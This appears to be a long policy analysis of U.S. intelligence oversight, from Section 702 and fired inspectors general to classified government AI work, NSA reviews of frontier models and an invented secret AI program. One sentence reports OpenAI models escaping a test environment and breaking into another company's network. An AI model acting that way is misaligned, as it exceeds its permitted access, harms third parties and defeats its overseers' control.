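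It is unclear when sorting messages becomes searching them. The FBI does not treat every use of a filter as a new search, and most people would not say they had searched their email when they sorted it by sender. But the rules exist to make an agent justify picking out a particular American, and in the example above, a good reason for reading the arms dealer's messages may not justify reading the lawyer's. Gerstell acknowledged that nobody has the data to show whether the filtered searches complied with the rules.

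The fall from almost three million searches to 57,094 is probably mostly real, because the end of one huge investigation and the change in the software's default setting can explain much of it. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are much less reliable. The law made recorded searches slower and riskier for employees, who could still use the easier filter, so some of the apparent decline may be searches they ran with the filter instead. There could have been a few hundred of these or many thousands.

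Even without the filter, the count depended on employees labeling their searches correctly. In a December 2024 report to the court, the government listed 2,275 FBI searches for Americans and 56 cases in which someone had mislabeled a search as not involving an American. The inspector general described an employee who had mislabeled a search to see the results without writing a justification.

### Section 702 expires but surveillance continues

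Congress passed short extensions of Section 702 in the spring of 2026 while members argued about the warrant requirement. Democratic support then collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead ODNI temporarily, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Members of both parties helped defeat the last attempts at a temporary extension, according to *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Associated Press, 2026), and the law expired on June 12.

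The surveillance did not stop, because the law's transition rules keep existing court approvals in force until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service. The court approved a year of surveillance on March 17, 2026, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. Companies must still hand over data, the law still protects them from lawsuits when they do, and the court still supervises the program.

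After that date, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. It could not get orders for anywhere near 350,000 people, since the court received only 637 applications for surveillance or searches in 2023–2024. Six days before the law expired, the Republican chairmen of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have officials look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap.

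By early December 2026 Congress had not renewed the law, though the heads of ODNI, the Justice Department and the CIA had written in November asking it to. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill before Democrats took control of both chambers in January. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted to act before then. He expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Wyden opposed any renewal in this session without major reforms, and more than 25 civil society groups objected to using the defense bill.

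The March 2026 opinion was still secret while members considered this. In April, the Senate intelligence committee's leaders from both parties had asked the executive branch to release it within 15 days. On November 24, the privacy group EPIC sued ODNI for a copy. EPIC says in its complaint that the government had 180 days to declassify and release the opinion and missed the September 13 deadline (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

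## 2017–2026: What overseers can do when the executive withholds information

Congress wrote its notice laws assuming that officials would mostly obey them. When officials withhold information, a committee has to use its own powers to get it, and most of those powers require a majority vote. A President whose party controls the committee is therefore less likely to face them. Since 2017 the intelligence committees have often divided by party over whether to press the executive, although the Senate committee's largest investigation of the period was bipartisan.

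### Two investigations of Russian interference

In January 2017 both intelligence committees, which Republicans controlled, began investigating Russia's interference in the 2016 election. The investigations also covered a Republican president's campaign.

In the Senate, the Republican chairman, Richard Burr, and the Democratic vice chairman, Mark Warner, ran the inquiry together. Their staff interviewed more than 200 witnesses over about three and a half years. In 2019 the committee subpoenaed the President's eldest son, which angered some other Republicans. It published five volumes and approved the last in 2020 by 14 votes to 1. That volume found that Paul Manafort, Trump's campaign chairman, had shared internal campaign information with a man the committee identified as a Russian intelligence officer. Republicans and Democrats agreed on the facts but wrote separate comments on whether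 this was collusion.

The House inquiry broke down within months. In March 2017 its chairman, Devin Nunes, viewed intelligence reports on the White House grounds and briefed Trump about them before telling the committee's Democrats. He stepped aside in April. The committee's Republicans ended the inquiry a year later with a report that passed on a party-line vote. They found no evidence of collusion and disputed the agencies' judgment that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Trump. Democrats said the majority had stopped before interviewing important witnesses.

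The Senate committee's nearly even membership probably helped, but Burr and Warner's willingness to work together seems to have mattered more. The committee was just as evenly divided in 2026, yet it split on party lines over what its members could discuss.

### How whistleblower complaints reach Congress

A 1998 law lets an intelligence employee take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The inspector general sends credible concerns to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass them to the intelligence committees. The 2019 complaint about Ukraine showed how an administration could interrupt this process.

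On July 25, 2019, President Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden while the White House was withholding $391 million in military aid. An intelligence official filed a complaint about the call on August 12. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead of forwarding it to Congress. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that he did not have to forward it, because the President does not belong to an intelligence agency and his phone call was not an intelligence activity.

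Atkinson could not send the complaint himself, but he could report that he and Maguire disagreed. On September 9 he told the committees that a complaint existed, but not what it was about. The House committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, subpoenaed it, newspapers reported its subject, and the Senate unanimously called for its release. The committees received it on September 25, two months after the phone call. By then Trump had released the aid. The House impeached him in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

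That April, Trump notified the committees that he was removing Atkinson. The law required 30 days' notice, but Trump put him on leave immediately. Trump told reporters that Atkinson had taken a "fake report" to Congress.

A later complaint, made in May 2025, took more than eight months to reach Congress. In it, a whistleblower accused Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, of restricting access to an intelligence report for political reasons. Her office called the complaint baseless and said the inspector general's office had not found the allegation against her credible. An employee whose complaint is not found credible can still take it to Congress, but must first get instructions on how to do so securely. The whistleblower's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of stalling, while Gabbard said nobody had told her until December that she needed to provide the instructions.

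The Gang of Eight saw a redacted version of the complaint in February 2026, around the time the Wall Street Journal reported the delay. Tom Cotton, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, said the complaint was not credible and officials had handled it lawfully. Warner disagreed about the handling. Even if Cotton was right about the complaint, the person it accused had controlled one of the steps in getting it to Congress.

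### Late notice and notice to one party

Several disputes in 2025 and 2026 concerned military operations, which have weaker notice rules than covert action. For an openly acknowledged attack, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to report within 48 hours. It does not specify which members he must consult, whereas a Gang of Eight briefing must include members of both parties.

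In June 2025 American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Republican leaders knew in advance, but Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said he learned of the attack from President Trump's social media post. The White House said it had called leaders of both parties. In September the military began attacking boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were carrying drugs. On October 29 officials briefed only Republican senators on the attacks and the legal case for them. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, protested, and a week later officials briefed leaders of both parties.

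On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Congressional leaders learned of the operation only after it had begun. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said earlier notice would have endangered the mission. Such a risk can justify a short delay, as with the Tehran rescue in 1980, but it would not excuse misleading Congress beforehand. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said officials had assured him three times that they were not seeking regime change.

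Compartments hinder oversight even without a dispute between the parties. In its August 2026 report on the next year's intelligence bill, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complained that barriers between military and intelligence special access programs in space "impede oversight". Its members had seen some of the military programs only through one-time access, which the defense committees had endorsed.

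### Removing the inspectors general

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump fired 17 inspectors general. They included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet agencies, and each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Robert Storch of the Defense Department, which runs most special access programs, was among those fired.

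Congress had strengthened the law in 2022, partly because of earlier removals such as Atkinson's. The President must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for removing each inspector general. Trump gave no notice, and eight of the 17 inspectors general he removed sued.

In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law when he fired the inspectors general. "That much is obvious," she wrote (The Washington Times, 2025). But she refused to reinstate them, reasoning that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). Trump could have reinstated them, given proper notice and fired them again, a problem she had raised at a hearing in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

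The notice law gives Congress a month to object before a President removes an inspector general, but it was never meant to prevent the removal. Under the ruling, a President who ignores the notice period faces little more than a judge's criticism.

### One member left on the privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which in 2014 had found the NSA's phone-record program unlawful, lost its three Democratic members in January 2025. On January 21 a White House official asked two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They did not, and the White House fired them. LeBlanc and Felten sued over their firing, but the third member, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not join the lawsuit.

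The case went to Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's phone-record violations as a FISA court judge. In May 2025 he ordered the government to reinstate the two men. The board's founding law does not expressly limit the President's power to fire members, but Walton inferred a limit from the board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Without that limit, he wrote, members would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

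An appeals court suspended his order on July 1. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three D.C. Circuit judges reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to protect an official from removal. They wrote that courts have inferred protection only for officials who decide cases, and that the board only analyzes and advises.

The Supreme Court then further weakened the board's legal position. On June 29, 2026, it ruled 6 to 3 that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed such protections. LeBlanc and Felten have a harder case than the commissioners did, because the trade commission's statute explicitly limited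 removal and the board's does not.

Their appeal, which had waited for the Supreme Court, still seemed to be open in November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with them. Days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel had considered removals from two obscure government boards.

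Meanwhile the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) had one member, the Republican Beth Williams, and needed three for a quorum. Its staff kept publishing under rules that the full board had adopted in October 2024. In April 2026 they issued a report that largely praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched for Americans too rarely. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), a critic at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called it "a BethCLOB report". The staff may have been right about the searches, but a board with one member cannot give readers opposing arguments from its members to compare, as it did in 2014 when two members published their disagreement with its legal conclusion.

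### The Senate committee divides over its 2027 bill

On May 20, 2026, almost exactly fifty years after the Senate created its intelligence committee, the committee met in private to consider the annual intelligence bill and its classified annex, and approved the bill 14 to 3. Five of the eight minority senators supported it, including Warner. *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Warner's office, praised the bill's "meaningful oversight", including of the agencies' use of AI.

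The earlier votes that day were much closer. Senator Ron Wyden had proposed two annex amendments about secret activities that troubled him. Cotton ruled that Wyden had missed the committee's filing deadline. Wyden appealed, and the nine Republicans outvoted all eight members of the minority to set the appeal aside.

Wyden replied that he had submitted the amendments five days before the meeting and that the majority had not let him even discuss the activities. In more than 25 years on the committee, he could not remember it refusing to consider an annex amendment, whenever a member had filed it. He and Martin Heinrich voted against the bill partly for this reason. They also objected to the activities themselves, which they could not describe. (Jon Ossoff cast the third vote against.)

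Congressional committees cannot function if members ignore deadlines, but enforcing one has more serious consequences for a classified annex than for a farm bill. Wyden could not make his argument in a public hearing, and senators outside the committee could not judge its merits without reading the annex.

The committee also rejected Wyden's whistleblower amendment, 8 to 9, again along party lines. The amendment would have restored protections that the committee had included in earlier bills, in some cases for five years. The bill does address the delay that the Gabbard complaint exposed, by requiring inspectors general to give whistleblowers security instructions within seven days. Wyden welcomed that, but said some whistleblowers do not want agency heads to see the details of their complaints at all.

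Senator Ron Wyden's statement *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026) calls the bill "a dramatic retreat for congressional oversight". His best evidence is that it would end Senate confirmation for the top lawyers of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and for the directors of the national centers for counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Who holds the legal posts matters a great deal, because one lawyer's secret opinions had supported Stellar Wind.

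Cotton and four other Republicans argued that the bill corrects abuses under President Biden. They listed these:

- The National Counterterrorism Center had analyzed domestic matters with no foreign connection.
- From 2021, the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security had done similar work on domestic terrorism. It had also collected information on Americans and supported a short-lived board on disinformation.
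- Avril Haines, Biden's intelligence director, had not told Congress about any changes in intelligence support for Israel after the October 2023 attacks, although the Defense Department had reported pauses in weapons shipments.

The bill would narrow the legal definition of intelligence, bar the Homeland Security office from collecting information on Americans, and require notice of major changes in intelligence sharing with Israel. It would also make agencies tell the committees when they refer an employee for prosecution or use certain powers to declassify information.

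These restrictions are real and would apply to Trump's officials too. Wyden himself worried about the counterterrorism center moving into domestic law enforcement. So "retreat" is too simple a description of the whole bill, although it fits the lost confirmations and the refused debate. But the majority's list covers only the previous administration, which could no longer withhold anything from the committee.

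### What Congress can still do

Congress can press officials to release information by attaching conditions to money they want. In late 2025, the Washington Post reported that the military had killed survivors of the first boat attack with a second strike. That December, Congress withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until his department gave the armed services committees unedited video of the attacks. Such a condition can work when members know what to ask for. It also has to pass both chambers, which is hard when few members know of a program, and it usually has to be part of a bill the President is willing to sign.

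**Nominations.** Senators can delay a nominee until they get an answer, as Pat Roberts did for the full intelligence committee before Michael Hayden's CIA hearing in 2006. This became somewhat less effective in 2025, when Senate Republicans changed the chamber's procedures to let them confirm many lower-ranking nominees in a single vote. A President can also use acting officials instead of nominees, as Trump did with Bill Pulte, and the 2027 bill would leave fewer nominees to block.

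A committee normally needs its majority's support to issue a subpoena and then needs someone to enforce it. The Justice Department does not usually prosecute officials who refuse on a President's instructions, so Congress has to sue. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He testified in June 2021, after a settlement and after Trump had left office. Schiff obtained the Ukraine complaint less than two weeks after subpoenaing it, but by then public pressure was intense and an impeachment inquiry had just opened.

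**Speeches and objections.** One senator can act without a majority by speaking on the floor or by refusing the unanimous consent that the Senate uses to move quickly. On April 30, 2026, when the majority leader sought consent to take up an extension of the surveillance law, Wyden reserved the right to object, according to the floor record on congress.wiki (2026). Such moves can win time or a concession, but the secrecy rules still limit what a senator can say. In a very short public letter to the CIA director in February 2026, Wyden disclosed only that he had sent a classified letter expressing "deep concerns" about CIA activities.

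The Senate's procedure for publishing secrets over the President's objection begins with a committee vote, so Senator Wyden could force a vote but would need at least one Republican to win it. The House procedure also favors the majority and the President. After the Republican memo on the FBI came out in 2018, the House committee voted to release the Democrats' reply, but Trump blocked it until officials had redacted parts of it. Members who publish secrets without committee approval still risk expulsion, and staff risk prison.

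Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They can then issue subpoenas and reopen the debate on the annex, but they will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, to cut off an activity he wants to continue.

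## 2018–2026: Classified uses of AI and what Congress is told

The U.S. government does much of its secret AI work with models it gets from companies. Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency has decided which unreleased models are powerful enough for the government to examine. Presidents have set most of the rules for this work, and the two main directives now in force do not require anyone to report to Congress. Members have often had to ask for information by letter or get it from the companies.

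### From Project Maven to frontier models

In 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven, which used software to pick out objects in drone footage. The next year reporters revealed that Google was working on it. Thousands of Google employees protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. The project continued with other suppliers, and soldiers now use a descendant called the Maven Smart System. The protest was a kind of fire alarm that intelligence programs rarely have, because the protesters did not depend on the government for their jobs.

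On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum that told agencies to use AI for national security and set rules for governing it, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. A companion document listed forbidden uses, such as removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons, and required agencies to keep inventories of their high-impact uses.

President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on June 5, 2026, and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Trump argued that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with bureaucracy and let agencies become dependent on single suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also accuses Biden's memorandum of imposing "ideological mandates". The new memorandum forbids unlawful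 surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, but the privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objects that it gives agencies little guidance on protecting people's rights. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

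The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure no company can switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. The requirement followed a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on classified networks. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

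Breaking Defense interpreted the memorandum as excluding Anthropic, except at the NSA, which was using Claude Mythos, one of the company's most capable models. The memorandum lets agencies grant waivers lasting up to a year. Agency heads must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

The government has a good argument for the rule on suppliers, because a commander cannot rely on a system that a company might disable during an operation. But a supplier that can refuse a request is one of the few outsiders able to check a secret program, and the rule makes refusing less effective.

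### Is there a state-held program?

The government has not announced a state-held frontier AI program. In its published directives, it mostly assumes that companies will build the best models and agencies will adapt them. If the government can keep running a company's model against the company's wishes, it has considerable control over the model, but the model is not state-held while the company can still offer it to other customers.

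The June memorandum does allow for a state-held program. It lets agencies develop AI themselves when commercial products do not meet their security or mission needs. It also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities to support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", and directs the Energy Department to develop AI for national security through its Genesis Mission, a program that applies AI to science. Officials had until early September to issue a classified annex. None of this is evidence that a secret program exists, but public documents would probably not mention one.

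### Executive Order 14409

The executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, concerns models that companies have not yet released. Its text, published by the White House, sets out this process:

1. Officials create classified tests of how well AI models can perform advanced cyber operations.
2. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
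3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Developers do not have to take part, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It contains no duty to report to Congress. The NSA could therefore examine a model, find a serious danger and agree on a response with the company without the order requiring anyone to tell a single legislator. (The NSA must still keep the intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities, but it could argue that testing a company's product is not one.)

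The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the order did not define a covered model or provide new funding for the work. It suggested that Congress consider whether to require some testing, and warned of gaps in coverage if large developers declined to take part.

Officials presented the finished framework to leading AI companies at the White House on August 4 and decided not to publish it. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese ones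 that worry Washington most. During a review, the government would keep the model in a secure environment, log access to it, and possibly limit its use by the company's own employees.

The administration does not appear to have publicly explained why it withheld the framework. There are good reasons to keep some of it secret, but they do not justify withholding all of it. Detailed tests could show foreign hackers which abilities the NSA fears most, and a developer who knew the tests could train a model to pass them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that some technical details should stay classified and compares the framework to export controls. Those rules have long included public limits, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The government could likewise publish the kinds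 of ability that trigger a review and the number of models it has reviewed, without revealing its tests.

Critics with different views on regulation disliked the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, objected to leaving the job to the national security agencies. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

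### How voluntary is the review?

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The department did not publicly disclose its security concern at first. It lifted the restrictions on June 30 after private negotiations. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model after discussions with the administration.

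*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes slowing them down. The administration had rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not find a clear reason for hiding it. A company that has watched the administration reject or pull back models may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

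His report also described months of private talks about encryption. Beginning in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results.

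The government first warned the public on December 2, when the NSA and two other cybersecurity offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had each found mathematical weaknesses and said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

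Secrecy was easier to defend here than for the review framework, because publishing a weakness before people can replace the affected encryption helps attackers. Even the careful warnings unsettled financial markets. VandeHei thought that the NSA's approach was smart and that the NSA was the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models.

These reasons don't justify keeping the intelligence committees uninformed, since their members routinely handle secrets of this kind. No briefing of the committees or the Gang of Eight on the encryption findings is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that none took place, because officials often don't announce such briefings. If the talks stayed within the executive branch and the companies, private firms knew about a national security problem for months without Congress's intelligence overseers being told.

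### What lawmakers heard and asked for

AI companies gave some of the best-documented briefings. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. They discussed new models that could find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic had considered its own too dangerous to release publicly. OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees that week. After an earlier session on models whose safeguards users had bypassed, Representative Andy Ogles, a Republican, said Congress was "light years behind".

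Company briefings can help members of Congress understand the technology, but a company chooses what to show and has commercial reasons to emphasize some dangers and play down others. It also may not know how agencies use its models on classified networks.

In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking how it decides to restrict a model, which officials decide and what legal powers they use. They asked for a public reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. In the letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they argued that officials using powers delegated by Congress must keep it "fully apprised". They also mentioned a July incident in which OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network.

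One of the five was Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). On September 14, after the letter's deadline had probably passed, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators. According to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), he wanted officials to explain how they test frontier models, how they keep advanced chips from China and how they would defend hospitals, power grids and other services against AI-enabled attacks. He complained that the testing framework was still secret. It is unclear whether the administration held the briefing or answered the five senators.

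Warner and Schumer both belong to the Gang of Eight, which receives private briefings, and outsiders cannot tell why they made their requests. The briefings may not have told them enough, or the senators may have known some of the answers and wanted colleagues or the public to hear them, as Senator Wyden did when he questioned James Clapper about phone records in 2013.

The October request came from Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees. According to *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026), they asked about press reports that Trump had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and had asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured Maduro the next month. Raskin and Garcia also cited an American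 strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children, and a case in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified, which they feared could have started a war with China.

Raskin and Garcia's letter treated these as examples of AI misuse, but it did not establish that a chatbot caused the school strike. They asked for a closed briefing by November 11 on, among other things, what records the White House keeps of its AI use. It is unclear whether they got it. If officials do not save their prompts and the model's responses, a committee investigating later may be unable to determine how much those responses influenced a decision, just as the Church Committee could not determine what presidents had known about assassination plots.

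### The AI provisions of the 2027 intelligence bill

The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would give Congress more regular information. Title VII, which covers AI, has eleven sections. The table shows what the intelligence committees would receive under the main sections, based on the text published by the U.S. Congress and the summary by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

| Section | What the government would do | What the committees would receive |
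|---|---|---|
| 701 | NSA shares intelligence on foreign threats with AI companies in a three-year trial | A report at least 90 days before the trial ends |
| 702 | Intelligence director reviews AI used to help choose targets for lethal attacks | A report within 180 days |
| 703 | Agencies track AI security incidents and prepare rules for AI agents | No new report |
| 705 | Agencies describe novel uses of AI they are considering | A classified report within 90 days, then every 180 days |
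| 707, 708 | Researchers study accidental escalation and attacks by hostile AI | Briefings within 180 days or 30 days after the work ends, whichever comes first |
| 709 | Intelligence director assesses the risks of exporting AI technology | An assessment at least 90 days before the government grants a license |
| 710 | NSA evaluates how the government handles flaws in AI systems | Reports and a briefing |

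Section 702 would require the report to name the AI tools that agencies use in targeting, and to state how much autonomy the tools have and whether a person must check their output before anyone else receives it. Section 706 would require labels on such output showing which model produced it, so that an officer reading a target file could tell where the information came from.

Section 703 covers AI agents, which can take actions on a computer system as well as give advice. Agencies would have to consider rules for logging what these agents do and reversing unauthorized actions. They would also track incidents in which someone compromised an AI system, but the section does not require them to report those incidents to Congress. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, credits Kelly, a Democrat on the committee, with several of the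 bill's measures on AI and potentially lethal decisions.

Section 705 is the provision closest to the notice rules for covert action. A use of AI counts as novel if it involves a capability missing from the agency's inventory, breaks a restriction listed there, or is "high-impact" under executive branch policy. For each novel use that an agency is considering for the coming year, the intelligence director would have to describe its purpose, risks, planned safeguards, testing so far and testing still needed. This information would be useful to an overseer while the agency can still change its plans.

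The bill does not guarantee that these reports will arrive before deployment, although the Senate committee's summary describes them that way. Suppose the director sends a report on March 1. Two weeks later, an agency decides to let an AI agent choose which intercepted messages its analysts read first, and it starts using the agent in June. The next report is not due until late August. Because the section covers only uses that agencies are considering, the agent might not appear in that report either. The Defense Department, by contrast, must give notice of each new special access program and then wait 30 days.

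The executive would also control part of the definition, because its policies determine which uses are high-impact. Trump's June memorandum replaced Biden's guidance and ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, so the scope of section 705 could change without a vote in Congress. The section would expire on October 1, 2032.

Title VII does not expressly require a report on the NSA's reviews of unreleased commercial models. This is probably because the committee approved the bill in May, before Trump signed the order that set up the reviews.

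The bill reached the Senate's calendar in August, after the committee approved it despite the dispute over its classified annex. In July, the House intelligence committee approved its own version, which would greatly increase spending on access to frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov. The two chambers must agree on one text before any of these duties become law. Congress passed the 2025 intelligence bill as part of the annual defense bill, and could do so again.

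### The intelligence director's second job

In early October 2026 Trump gave Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the added job of leading the White House's work on AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that the job includes broad questions of domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton chairs a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after Trump's preferred name for AI. VandeHei thought the NSA's hidden role in AI safety had almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, because the director oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

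Clayton also became the administration's main voice on its agreement with the industry. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). They include independent audits, and Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). When the encryption findings became public in December, Clayton reminded the companies of their promises.

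Combining the two jobs could help Congress, because intelligence directors regularly appear before the committees and have a legal duty to keep them informed, while White House advisers often refuse to testify on the ground that a President needs confidential advice. But that duty covers only intelligence activities. If a committee asked Clayton about a model that the administration had held back, he could answer as intelligence director or decline as the President's adviser on AI. In the Iran-Contra affair, officials used a similar uncertainty over whether a spending ban applied to White House staff.

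The two jobs also give Clayton conflicting responsibilities. He leads agencies under orders to adopt frontier models quickly, and he helps set policy for the companies that sell those models. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split the commission. Under section 705, Clayton would also tell the committees about the risks of the agencies' new uses of AI.

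## Testing the design on a secret frontier AI program

No state-held frontier AI program is publicly known, so the case below applies the law as it stood in early December 2026 to an invented one, Project Alder.

In March, the government secretly begins training a model more capable than any company has released. In September, officials start using the finished model to write code and run experiments to help build its successor. The following March, they give a copy to the National Security Agency, which uses it to sort intercepted messages and break into foreign computer networks. In one version of the case, the Defense Department runs Alder as a special access program, and in the other, the CIA runs it as a controlled access program.

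### Training begins

The Defense Department would have to tell the armed services and appropriations committees about Alder, then wait 30 days before starting it. After that, the committees could not count on regular reports, because the duty to report annually on special access programs appears to have ended in 2021. They could still ask questions whenever the department requested money, and the U.S. Code bars the Secretary of Defense from cutting off their access to classified programs under their jurisdiction. The intelligence committees have no right to notice of a new special access program, and officials could also argue that training a general-purpose model for the military is not an intelligence activity.

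The CIA would have to notify both intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the party leaders before creating Alder, and could not spend money on it until it had done so. Briefings would follow at least twice a year, and under the U.S. Code any of those committees or leaders could ask for another at any time. The Director of National Intelligence would also have to report each year on whether the program and each of its compartments was justified.

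A nuclear weapons laboratory could also host the project, since the Energy Department already develops AI for national security. The defense committees would again be notified, because the U.S. Code requires the department to report its new special access programs to them.

No court would have to approve the training. The FISA court might have a role if Alder's developers wanted to train the model on messages that agencies had collected under the court's orders, because those orders limit what agencies may keep and share about Americans. But the judges would learn of such a plan only if the government told them.

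### The model starts doing AI research

By September the model is speeding up work on its own successor. This may be the most consequential step in the case, but in the Defense Department version it triggers no new notice. In the CIA version, the next regular briefing would have to describe what the program had been doing. Officials would also have to notify Congress before creating a new compartment for the research, though they could avoid that notice by keeping the research in an existing one.

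The intelligence agencies must also report any "significant anticipated intelligence activity" in writing. Officials could say that a model writing software is not one.

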